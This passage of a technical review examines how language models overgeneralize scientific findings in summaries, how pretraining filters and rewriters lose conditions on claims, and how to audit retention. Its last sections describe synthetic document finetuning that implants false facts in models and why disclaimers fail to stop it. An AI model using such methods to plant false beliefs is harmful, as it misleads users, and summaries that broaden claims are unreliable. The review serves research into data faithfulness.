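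The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise new studies for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. An odds ratio is not a ratio of percentages, so if 20% of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would. This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out the Claude models, which did best on abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that university press offices and marketing departments, which have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than the doctors.

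The team concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralize more. On the medical abstracts with the plain prompt, the overall rate rose from 31% for Llama 2 to 69% for Llama 3.3, and from 30% for GPT-4 Turbo to 45% for ChatGPT-4o, before falling to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5. Part of the difference may come from the testing method, because on these abstracts the team ran the older models through a programming interface with a known temperature, but most of the newer ones through their public websites, with hidden settings.

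In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may exaggerate because their training texts contain broad claims. Peters adds that many of the texts being summarized made no broad claims, but their summaries did. The experiment did not test whether training texts cause the exaggeration.

Newer models have replaced all ten, so these rates may be a poor guide to current systems. There seems to be no full replication on 2026 models. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and a test on one article can't show whether the problem has gone away, but the result does make the experiment worth repeating.

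### Is the source the right standard?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence supported each broader claim, so some of the claims they counted as overgeneralizations may have been true.

Grawitch objects mainly to this standard. He argues that an abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, and that readers expect a summary to interpret the results as well as compress them. Authors themselves go much further in their discussion sections. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect normal differences between abstracts and summaries. He considers the study good evidence of how closely summaries follow a text, but thinks it cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

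Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this, agreeing that generalizing is essential to science and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them. They argue that a summary should still be judged against its source, because a user who asks only for a summary should get the scope of the original. The original researchers may also have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

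Abstracts may not be as cautious as Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The ratings came from a model and covered strength rather than scope, but the result suggests that an abstract can be too lenient a standard as well as too strict.

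The objection about genre is weaker for training data. A developer who rewrites a medical page for training usually wants the same claims in different words, and a model trained on the rewrite may never be trained on the original. Fidelity to the original text is therefore the right thing to measure, although a faithful rewrite of an overgeneralized paper would repeat its overgeneralizations.

### What the three features miss

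The features are indirect signs of scope. One abstract said that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery (an operation for weight loss) "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" and kept the population and the comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee still list it as a broadened claim.

The opposite error is also possible. If "the drug lowered blood sugar in teenagers" becomes "the drug lowered blood sugar", the sentence can still count as restricted because it is in the past tense and contains no recommendation, even though it no longer mentions the age group.

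Sources that already contain a generalized conclusion are a larger problem, because the measure cannot register any further broadening. Of the 200 abstracts in the full set, 108 had one. Only 20 of these were medical, and the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from general science journals. Such conclusions are typical of scientific writing. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) found in *Generic language in scientific communication* that almost 90% of the psychology papers they examined summarised their results with a generic in the title, highlights or abstract.

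Guidelines, too, normally use the present tense and make recommendations. If "In adults, CT is the usual first scan for suspected appendicitis" loses "in adults", the claim counts as generalized both before and after, so the measure shows no change, even though the loss could lead to a child having an unnecessary CT scan.

Tense may also have little effect on what readers understand. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, Clelland and Haigh (2025) showed 101 adults 18 real news headlines. Each person saw a headline in one of three forms, such as "Exercise helps teens quit smoking", "Exercise helped teens quit smoking" or "Exercise helps some teens quit smoking", and estimated what share of the group would benefit. The average estimates were 54.2% for the generic, 55.0% for the past tense and 50.0% for the version with "some". The past tense made no significant difference,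 and even "some" made only a small one. A rewriter that changes "helped" to "helps" may therefore mislead the public less than the coding implies.

### How people and models interpret generics

In the later study *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked whether different readers take the same sentence to cover the same people. They recruited 192 laypeople and 240 experts with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used 18 one-sentence conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", each in a generic form, in the past tense and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants rated each conclusion from 1 to 5 on how broadly it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it or read further.

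Across all groups, the past tense lowered breadth ratings by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. The past tense also made claims slightly more credible (by 0.05), while hedging made them less credible (by 0.14).

The first two columns of numbers below show how far each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's. The last column shows how much the group's reaction differed from laypeople's when a generic became a past-tense claim. A negative number there means the group's rating of breadth fell further than laypeople's.

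| Group | Breadth of generics | Credibility of generics | Reaction to past tense (breadth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.49 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.28 |

Scientists who write "statins reduce" may thus mean a narrower claim than their readers take from it, and the models interpret it more broadly still. The past tense also narrowed a claim more for specialists than for laypeople. This difference partly reconciles the study with Clelland and Haigh's, which had no separate expert group. Peters and colleagues now doubt that asking authors to use the past tense will reliably stop the public from overgeneralizing, though Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended it for chatbot summaries a year earlier.

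When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") in 52% of its responses and DeepSeek in only 4%. Among people who stated a preference, 6% chose the generic and 64% preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek read generics more broadly than any other group did but rarely chose to write one, so reading generics broadly does not seem enough to explain why models produce broad summaries.

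A high rating may still be reasonable. DeepSeek often justified its answers with related research, and the evidence that statins work, for example, comes from more than one trial. The participants saw each conclusion without the rest of its paper, and the study did not measure what they already knew about the topic. For measuring scope, the results mainly point to a risk in using LLM judges, because a judge that reads past-tense claims more broadly than specialists do may overlook a change that matters to specialists. Asking whether a rewrite still states the age group is probably safer than asking how broad it sounds.

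### Two findings on temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, so they recommend a low temperature for important summaries. Belem and colleagues, however, found that greedy decoding (temperature 0) increased certainty distortion. Both findings can be true because the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
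|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarising whole abstracts | Rewriting single sentences |
| Models | GPT, Llama and Claude models from 2023 and 2024 with an adjustable temperature | Five models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Comparison | 0 against 0.7 | 0 against 1, without the least likely words |
| What counts | At least one of three signs of broad scope | Any change in certainty, up or down |
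| Who decides | Human coders | An LLM judge that compares both texts |

The measure alone could explain the conflict. If "the drug may have helped these patients" becomes "the drug helped these patients", the claim becomes more certain but still covers the same patients. Greedy decoding could make this kind of change more common and present-tense generalizations rarer.

The models matter too. Peters and Chin-Yee could set the temperature only through a programming interface, so their result does not cover ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek or the newer Claude models. Llama 3.3 had the largest increase in certainty distortion under greedy decoding and also the highest rate of overgeneralization at a temperature of 0.7. Running Llama 3.3 at several temperatures on the same texts, with both measures, would help show which difference matters.

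Researchers often choose temperature 0 to make outputs reproducible, as *Faithful by Design* (2026) did in its study of clinical trial summaries. A developer who does the same for training text should measure scope and certainty separately at that setting.

### A coding sheet for scope

A more direct method is to list the conditions in the source and check whether each one is still in the rewrite. The sheet below keeps Peters and Chin-Yee's three features and adds population, dose, period, place and exceptions. The example compares the conclusion of an abstract about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, with Llama 3.3's summary of it.

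The trial tested dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or insulin. It found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Llama wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes.

| Item | Source | Summary | Code |
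|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | No, it reports one trial | Yes, about the drug in general | Broader |
| Tense | Past ("was superior") | Present ("is") | Broader |
| Recommendation | None | "Treatment option" | Borderline |
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without other drugs | Youths with type 2 diabetes | Kept |
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not stated | Lost |
| Period | 26 weeks | Not stated | Lost |
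| Place | Not stated | Not stated | Not in source |
| Exceptions | No effect on BMI | Not stated | Lost |

The source states four of the five added conditions, and the summary keeps one of those four, a retention rate of 25%. Peters and Chin-Yee cite this summary as implying much broader benefits than the trial supports. The sheet shows which omissions make the claim broader. A doctor who read the summary would still know the age group, but not that the evidence stops at 26 weeks.

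A summary can only lose a condition that the source stated, so "place" does not count against the summary. It would count in an example from Stuff, where Peters and Chin-Yee wrote a conclusion about 498 European patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The shortened version, "Patients with multiple myeloma benefit from the new treatment", omits Europe and a warning that the results may not apply to older or less fit people.

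The conclusion does not mention safety, so a coder should separately check whether the rest of the abstract supports "safe" before marking the word as an addition.

Some readers may need other rows. *Faithful by Design* treats dosing and patient selection as essential in summaries for healthcare providers, but in summaries for organisations that pay for treatment, it gives more weight to how a drug compares with the alternatives. A sheet for those organisations would need a row for the comparison. Llama's summary would fail that row because it changed "superior to placebo" to "effective".

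The codes should be few and concrete, especially if a model fills in the sheet. When Fu and colleagues let three models grade conclusions with four labels instead of two, the models' average score for agreement with the human grades fell from 0.53 to 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models often chose the extra labels, "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence", which the human graders had not used. A concrete question such as "Does the rewrite state the dose?" leaves less room for this kind of disagreement. Even so, the high agreement between Peters and Chin-Yee's coders applies only to their three features, so a team that adopts the longer sheet should have two people code the same sample before relying on the retention rates it produces.

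## Checking data filters and rewriting before training

Developers can use a certainty judge or a scope sheet to compare a source with its rewrite. But before a web page reaches a model, other programs may delete it, cut lines from it or split it into pieces, and these steps leave no rewrite to compare. Developers can find the conditions lost in these steps only if they keep the original text and a record of what each program did to it.

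### Five ways to separate a claim from its condition

Suppose a hospital page recommends CT as the first scan for suspected appendicitis in adults and ultrasound in children. Each operation below could keep the advice about CT in the training data but drop the restriction to adults.

| Operation | Possible loss | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping documents by quality score | The hospital page goes, while a general page that recommends CT stays | The page has a score in the log but no text in the output | Within one topic, compare how often claims have conditions just above and just below the cutoff |
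| Cutting lines or sections | A footnote about children goes | Missing line numbers, or an asterisk with no footnote | Search the deleted lines for conditions on claims that stayed |
| Removing near-duplicates | The adult version of a leaflet stays and the children's version goes | A group of matched pages with one survivor | Compare the group word by word for different ages, doses, dates and negations |
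| Splitting into chunks | The heading "Adults" and the advice end up in different chunks | A chunk that starts in the middle of a section | Compare the output with the whole document |
| Extracting short facts | "CT is the usual first scan" becomes an item in a list | A fact without a condition whose source has one | Match each fact to its source sentence and the headings above it |

Some filters delete lines based on their punctuation. One rule from C4, an older collection of web text, keeps only lines that end in a mark such as a full stop, so it would delete a bullet point that reads "Not for children under 12". According to *GneissWeb* (2025), the developers of FineWeb, a newer collection of 15 trillion tokens, adopted C4's other quality rules but left this one out. Other pipelines use a model to choose which lines to keep. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a line classifier that, when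 it makes mistakes, tends to keep poor lines rather than delete good ones. That is safer for footnotes, which can look like clutter.

FineWeb's developers also removed near-duplicates within each web crawl using MinHash, a method that estimates how many short word sequences two pages share. Two 1,000-word leaflets might be identical except that one has "adults" where the other has "children". If the program compares sequences of five words, each leaflet has 996 of them, and the changed word affects only five. The leaflets share 991 of 1,001 distinct sequences, or 99%, so the program would treat them as copies at almost any threshold, and which one it keeps may have nothing to do with content.

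Splitting a document does no harm if the pieces are rejoined unchanged, but it can lose a qualification when a program drops or rewrites one piece without the others. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into chunks of at most 1,024 tokens, processes each one separately and joins the results. If the heading "Adults" ends one chunk and the advice starts the next, the model that rewrites the second chunk never receives the heading. A checker that compares the second chunk with its rewrite will find nothing missing, because the heading was never in that chunk.

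A short fact can keep its conditions when it is rewritten. In an example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), the source states that the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, was developed in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s in the military domain. The rewrite is a question about the method's origin with a one-line answer, and it keeps the country, the decades and the military setting. But those conditions were the answer to the question. If the question were which scan comes first, the answer would be "CT", and the condition "in adults" could be left out.

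### What quality filters favour

FineWeb-Edu, a widely used subset of FineWeb, shows how much text a quality filter can remove. Its developers had a large language model rate about 450,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that keeping only pages that score at least 3 removes about 92% of FineWeb. *GneissWeb* gives the size of the filtered dataset as 1.3 trillion tokens at a threshold of 3 and 5.4 trillion at a threshold of 2, so raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes about 4 trillion tokens.

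Writing style affects this score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. All three classifiers they tested gave the new versions higher scores. FineWeb-Edu's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of the documents scored 2 or less before the rewrite and passed a threshold of 3 after it. The researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies, so these figures are approximate. They also found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scores some subjects, such as science, higher than others.

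These classifiers can process only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Unless a developer scores a long page in pieces, a section on exceptions near the end doesn't affect whether the filter keeps the page.

Other filters learn to tell a small set of good documents from the general web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a document *x* the score

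s(*x*) = p_good(*x*) / (p_good(*x*) + p_web(*x*)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the general web. A page that is equally likely in both scores 0.5. A page that is less than half as likely in the good set but ten times rarer on the web scores 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.4 + 0.1). The filter therefore penalises a page for resembling ordinary web text, even if it also resembles the good set. The study concludes that "quality" in this sense is close to similarity of style or subject.

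None of these studies counted qualifications, so it is unclear whether the filters raise or lower the share of claims that are qualified. A hospital leaflet in plain language could qualify its claims as carefully as an encyclopedia does and still be filtered out. Developers can check their own corpus by counting the qualified claims in pages just above and just below the cutoff. The pages should all cover the same topic, because the filter's preference for certain subjects could otherwise explain any difference.

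### How developers rewrite text: the case of FinePhrase

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) showed that paraphrasing web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's could improve pretraining for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. A year later, NVIDIA rephrased about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC training set. The practice is now common, and FinePhrase, an open dataset released in April 2026, is one of the best-documented examples.

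Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, first compared ways of making such data. In each trial they rewrote web pages, mixed the results half and half with original text, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. These tested general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, language understanding, mathematics and questions about tables. Four new prompts did better than DCLM, the strongest ordinary web collection in the comparison:

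| Format | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|
| Math | A word problem based on numbers or relationships in the document, with a worked solution |
| FAQ | The key questions a reader would have, with clear, direct answers |
| Table | A table of the key information, then one question and answer based on it |
| Tutorial | A step-by-step guide that preserves all essential information |

Only the tutorial prompt includes an instruction to preserve all essential information, and none of the four prompts mentions conditions, exceptions or certainty. The phrase "clear, direct answers" could even lead the model to leave them out.

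To make FinePhrase, the team ran these prompts on FineWeb documents with SmolLM2, an open model with only 1.7 billion parameters. This produced 1.35 billion texts, totaling 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU hours. A model trained on the table version, again mixed with original text, reached an average benchmark score of 17.18, compared with 13.77 for DCLM.

Those scores are good evidence that the data improves a model's benchmark results, but poor evidence that the rewrites are faithful. When the team examined 10,000 math outputs from each of six models, only 57.3% of SmolLM2's equations were correct, compared with 78.9% for the similarly sized Qwen 3. Nearly a quarter of SmolLM2's "math" texts contained no digits. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites averaged 16.55 across the four formats, compared with 14.49 for models trained on Qwen 3's. The researchers attribute this to the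 greater variety of SmolLM2's rewrites, since 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same ten characters. If a generator can get four in ten equations wrong and still rank first, it could also drop many conditions without lowering its score.

Small generators also did better on the benchmarks. With the math prompt, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters produced better training data than one with 27 billion (15.31 against 14.76). These scores don't measure whether the smaller model kept as many conditions.

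In one published sample, SmolLM2 rewrote a web page about devices that measure how much blood the heart pumps in several formats. The FAQ and tutorial repeatedly mention children, while the math and table outputs mention only "patients". The FAQ names a single device as suitable for children, but the tutorial also recommends two others for children's intensive care. The paper gives the page's location in a web archive but does not print its text, so the samples alone do not prove that a qualification was lost. However, the differences between them show that an audit has to cover each format separately.

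### What current pipelines check

Niklaus and colleagues audited FinePhrase's method for repetitive openings, correct arithmetic and overlap with the benchmark questions. They did not report checking whether rewriting preserved the conditions stated in the original text.

Other teams test general faithfulness. *Recycling the Web* (2025) tested ReWire, a method in which a 70-billion-parameter model plans and rewrites poor documents, by comparing embeddings of 1,000 documents before and after rewriting. The average similarity was high, but some rewrites changed the content significantly. Embedding similarity is also a weak test of whether conditions are preserved, since it can stay high even when a rewrite reverses a sentence's meaning.

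Yu and Xiong built faithfulness into the training of their rewriter, RePro. They rewarded it for improving the quality score, keeping the meaning similar, preserving the structure, and staying within 125% of the source's length. The length reward has no lower limit, so a rewrite that deletes every exception still earns it. The meaning reward depends on BERTScore, which barely changed when hedges disappeared from Du and colleagues' hospital documents.

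The RePro evaluation comes closer to measuring a retention rate. Across 30,000 texts, it extracted the key points of each source and checked whether the rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted them. RePro's rewrites supported 95%. This is a strong result for general content, but it depends on how the key points are worded. If the source says "in adults, CT is the usual first scan" and the extracted point is only "CT is the usual first scan", a rewrite that omits the age group still passes.

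For their later system, SynPro, Yu and Xiong trained a small judge model on 10,000 labels from a larger model to decide whether a reformatted text is faithful to its source. The judge matched 95% of the held-out labels, though these came from a model rather than people. They then rewarded the generator for texts that the judge classified as faithful. But because the judge classifies each text as a whole, it may miss a single dropped condition among twenty.

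Huang and colleagues have the most direct check. A large model compares each chunk with its rewrite and looks for lost information and invented facts. If the rewrite fails, the large model writes a corrective instruction and the rewriter tries again, up to five times. If the rewrite still fails, the team removes that rewriting step from the plan. But the loop does not verify every rewrite in the final corpus, because the team used it to prepare about 300,000 training examples for a smaller model, which then decides how to process each new chunk.

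They compared methods on a sample of 700,000 documents, and their own method lost information far less often than RePro or ReWire. ReWire lost and invented more information than RePro but appeared to do better on some knowledge benchmarks. This is a second case in which less faithful rewriting coincided with better scores.

None of these five pipelines reports how many conditions survive rewriting. Several already use a model to compare the source with the rewrite, so having that model also check for missing conditions should not be difficult.

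### A retention audit

An audit starts by sampling qualified claims from the original documents before any filtering. The sample should include enough claims from each domain to give separate results for medicine, law, science and software manuals, since a random sample of the web could contain very few drug doses. The auditor then weights each domain's result by its true share of the corpus to estimate the overall loss of qualifications.

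Searching for words such as "may" and "except" quickly finds candidates, but it misses conditions in headings, table columns and neighbouring sentences. People should therefore find part of the sample by reading whole documents chosen at random.

The auditor records each item as a claim and a condition, notes where the condition appears, and looks for both in the output. An invented page about appendicitis might give these records:

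| Claim | Condition | Where it appears | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT is the usual first scan | In adults | Same sentence | "CT is the usual first scan." | Claim kept, condition lost |
| Ultrasound comes first | In children | Section heading | Neither | Both lost |
| MRI is an option | After an unclear ultrasound | Previous sentence | "If ultrasound is unclear, MRI is an option." | Both kept |

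One of the three claims kept its condition, so the retention rate is 33%. The two losses need separate counts because dropping the ultrasound advice leaves a gap in the corpus, while keeping the CT advice without its condition adds a rule that is wrong for children.

A claim is easy to find in the output if every text keeps the ID of its source document. If a program has moved or combined facts, an embedding search can find likely passages, and an LLM judge can then answer a concrete question such as "Does this passage limit the advice to adults?" A certainty judge checks hedges. The judge must consider the whole source document, including its headings, and all the rewrites made from it.

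People should then read a sample of the flagged losses. Some will be harmless, for example if the text loses "in adults" but the page's title is "Appendicitis in adults". Others will share a cause, such as a prompt or a chunk boundary, that a developer can fix once for millions of documents.

### Correcting for the checker's errors

An LLM judge misses some losses and reports others that did not happen. Let θ be the true share of conditions lost and p the share that the checker flags. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of real losses that it flags. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of surviving conditions that it correctly passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flags consist of detected losses and false alarms:

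p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. To estimate q₁ and q₀, people have to label some of the conditions by hand.

Suppose the checker flags 240 of 1,000 conditions as lost, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected loss is

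θ = (0.24 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.2375,

or about 24%, and the retention rate is about 76%. The correction hardly changes the result because the errors nearly cancel out. Of the 240 flags, about 202 are real losses and 38 are false alarms, while the checker misses another 36 losses. With a sensitivity of 0.50, the same 240 flags would mean a loss of 42%.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. If the sensitivity and specificity came from 100 lost and 100 surviving conditions, a 95% interval for the loss would run from roughly 18% to 29%. Even this interval assumes that losses are independent, but one bad rewrite can remove several conditions at once. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced a similar problem when correcting for the errors of a judge that compared peer-review comments. It resampled whole papers, rather than single comments, 10,000 times and redrew the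 judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. An auditor can do the same with whole documents.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.9, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point change in the flag rate moves the estimated loss by ten points. A poor checker can also flag nothing at all, as happened on one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a judge of automated transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known types of fault. The study concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge provides almost no information about the true rate.

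A checker's error rates may also differ between formats. A checker that notices missing age groups in an FAQ may overlook them in a table, where the age could be in a column heading. Assuming the same sensitivity for both would make one format look better than it is, so each format needs its own hand-labelled sample.

### Losses over several passes

A document may go through a rewriter more than once, for instance when one developer uses a dataset that another has already rephrased. If 80 statements are qualified at the start and each pass retains 75% of the remaining qualifications, 60 are left after the first pass and 45 after the second:

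80 × 0.75 = 60, and 60 × 0.75 = 45.

Only 56% of the original qualifications remain, although each pass on its own has a retention rate of 75%.

The constant rate is an assumption. Conditions that survive the first pass may be the hardest to remove, such as those in the middle of a sentence. If the second pass kept 90% of them, 54 would remain. In Belem and colleagues' repeated paraphrases, certainty changed mostly in the first round for scientific findings but kept rising for X-ray sentences, so the rate probably depends on the kind of text.

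### Regenerate, keep the original or reject

When a rewrite loses a condition, the developer can generate another rewrite, use the original text or leave the document out. Huang and colleagues' loop suggests trying another rewrite first. The prompt should name what is missing, for example "state that this advice is for adults". If a few attempts fail, the original is usually the better choice, as long as it is readable.

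Keeping original text doesn't have to reduce a model's performance. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, mixing originals with rewrites scored better than rewrites alone for all four formats, with the tutorial score rising from 12.32 to 14.30. Huang and colleagues either drop about 35% of chunks or leave them unchanged, which also saves computing time. These results don't show whether a model learns a condition that appears in the original but not in the rewrites beside it.

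Rejecting the whole document should be the last resort, because it removes carefully qualified pages most often. Suppose a rewriter keeps each condition with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. A rule that rejects any document with a lost condition would then discard 5% of pages with one condition and 64% of pages with 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Repeated rewriting also can't fix losses that the checker misses. In the worked example, the checker passes 760 conditions, of which about 36 (4.7%) are lost. If new rewrites have the same loss rate and the checker makes the same errors, about 4.7% of the conditions that eventually pass will still be missing. The final estimate should therefore come from people or a different checker.

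### Cost, coverage and cautious but poor text

Auditing a sample takes about as much work for a billion documents as for a million. With 1,000 independent conditions and a perfect checker, a measured loss of 24% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, however large the corpus is. A sample of this size is enough to compare two prompts or to detect that a rewriter loses a quarter of the conditions. To find rare but dangerous losses, such as a missing warning about one drug in pregnancy, a developer needs a separate sample of high-risk claims.

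Checking every rewrite takes much more compute, and how much depends heavily on the size of the model. Yu and Xiong report that rephrasing 72 billion tokens took 63,360 GPU-hours with ReWire's large model and 727 with the smallest version of RePro, including its training. A check takes less time than a rewrite because the model reads more than it writes, but a large checker could still use more GPU time than a small rewriter. Training a small judge, as in SynPro, and using it first on medicine, law and other domains where a missing condition can do harm would take less compute.

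If developers use the audit as another quality score and keep the text with the most qualifications, they may keep vague speculation that is full of "may" and "possibly". A model trained to raise that score could also add these words without any reason. Yu and Xiong saw something similar when they rewarded a rewriter with the score of a quality classifier. The rewriter adopted an academic tone, which raised the score without improving the text.

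A retention rate avoids part of this problem because it compares each rewrite with its own source, so extra hedges don't raise it. But it doesn't measure whether the source was worth keeping. A program that copies a bad page word for word has a retention rate of 100%, which is why Yu and Xiong did not train a version of RePro on faithfulness alone. Developers need to judge the source's quality separately, and to count added qualifications as well as lost ones.

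## Whether training teaches the qualifications that the text contains

A corpus can keep every qualification and still produce a model that recommends CT for a seven-year-old. For a document with tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T, pretraining lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

which measures how badly the model predicted the text. Nothing in this formula checks whether the model applies a warning to the claim it limits. In "CT is the usual first scan for suspected appendicitis. This applies only to adults", the model predicts "CT" before it reaches the second sentence, so the limit can't affect that prediction. The model may learn to write the second sentence after the first and still answer "CT" when a parent asks about a child.

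Putting the condition first lets the model use it but doesn't force it to. Suppose a model that ignores age gives CT a probability of 90% and ultrasound 10%, while a model that uses age gives the right scan 95%. On "In adults, the usual first scan is CT", using the age lowers the loss by ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. On "In children, the usual first scan is ultrasound", it lowers the loss by ln(0.95/0.10), or about 2.25, about 40 times as much. These probabilities are invented, but in general, using a condition lowers the loss most in text where the condition changes the answer.

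A model may also learn a fact without using it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, their choices matched the false answer only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the choices of the models trained on true documents. The two figures are on different scales, but they show that a model's answers to direct questions are a poor predictor of how it will use a fact.

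### How researchers implant a false fact

The most detailed evidence on whether models learn from warnings in training text comes from research on false facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) studied *synthetic document finetuning*, which further trains a finished model on many machine-written documents that present a chosen claim as true.

The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then comes up with ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them. For each claim, the team mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They did this for 24 false claims in four classes:

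| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model has already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the model's training data ends earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of recent events, but is conceivable |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
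| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The researchers say a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like genuine knowledge. They tested this in three ways, using false claims such as one that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. First, they tested whether the belief generalized by giving the model related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they tested whether it was robust by telling the model that its recent training had contained something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true from false statements using the model's internal activations, and checked whether the probes classified the implanted claim as true or false.

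Synthetic documents usually produced beliefs that passed the first two kinds of test, except when the claims were egregious. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On the strictest version of the probe test, only the most plausible claims were indistinguishable from real knowledge.

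### Warnings at the top of a document

Slocum and colleagues then added a disclaimer to the top of every synthetic document. A short version warned that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which called the document a fake from "Makebelievistan", worked no better. Disclaimers in synthetic chats also helped only with egregious claims.

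When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the content as false. They may not use this ability during training, or they may use it and still learn the false claim. The experiment can't show which of these happens.

The training loss may partly explain this. A 20-token disclaimer makes up about 4% of a 520-token document, and the other 500 tokens are the same whether or not the model applies the warning to them. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, also suggests that the small number of warning tokens may matter, though neither study tested this directly.

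Penman found disclaimers just as weak in a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, even with warnings at both the start and end of each document. One of the false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The others were about an invented dentist, 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the claim as false after each kind of training. The section on contrasting examples below explains the remedies in the last two rows.

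| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with warnings | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| Goggles | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The result for the dentist without warnings has an interval of 20 points either way, so the fall from 30 to 0 doesn't show that warnings backfire. But the warnings didn't clearly help with any of the four claims, including the absurd one about Sheeran.

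### Training a model to pretend

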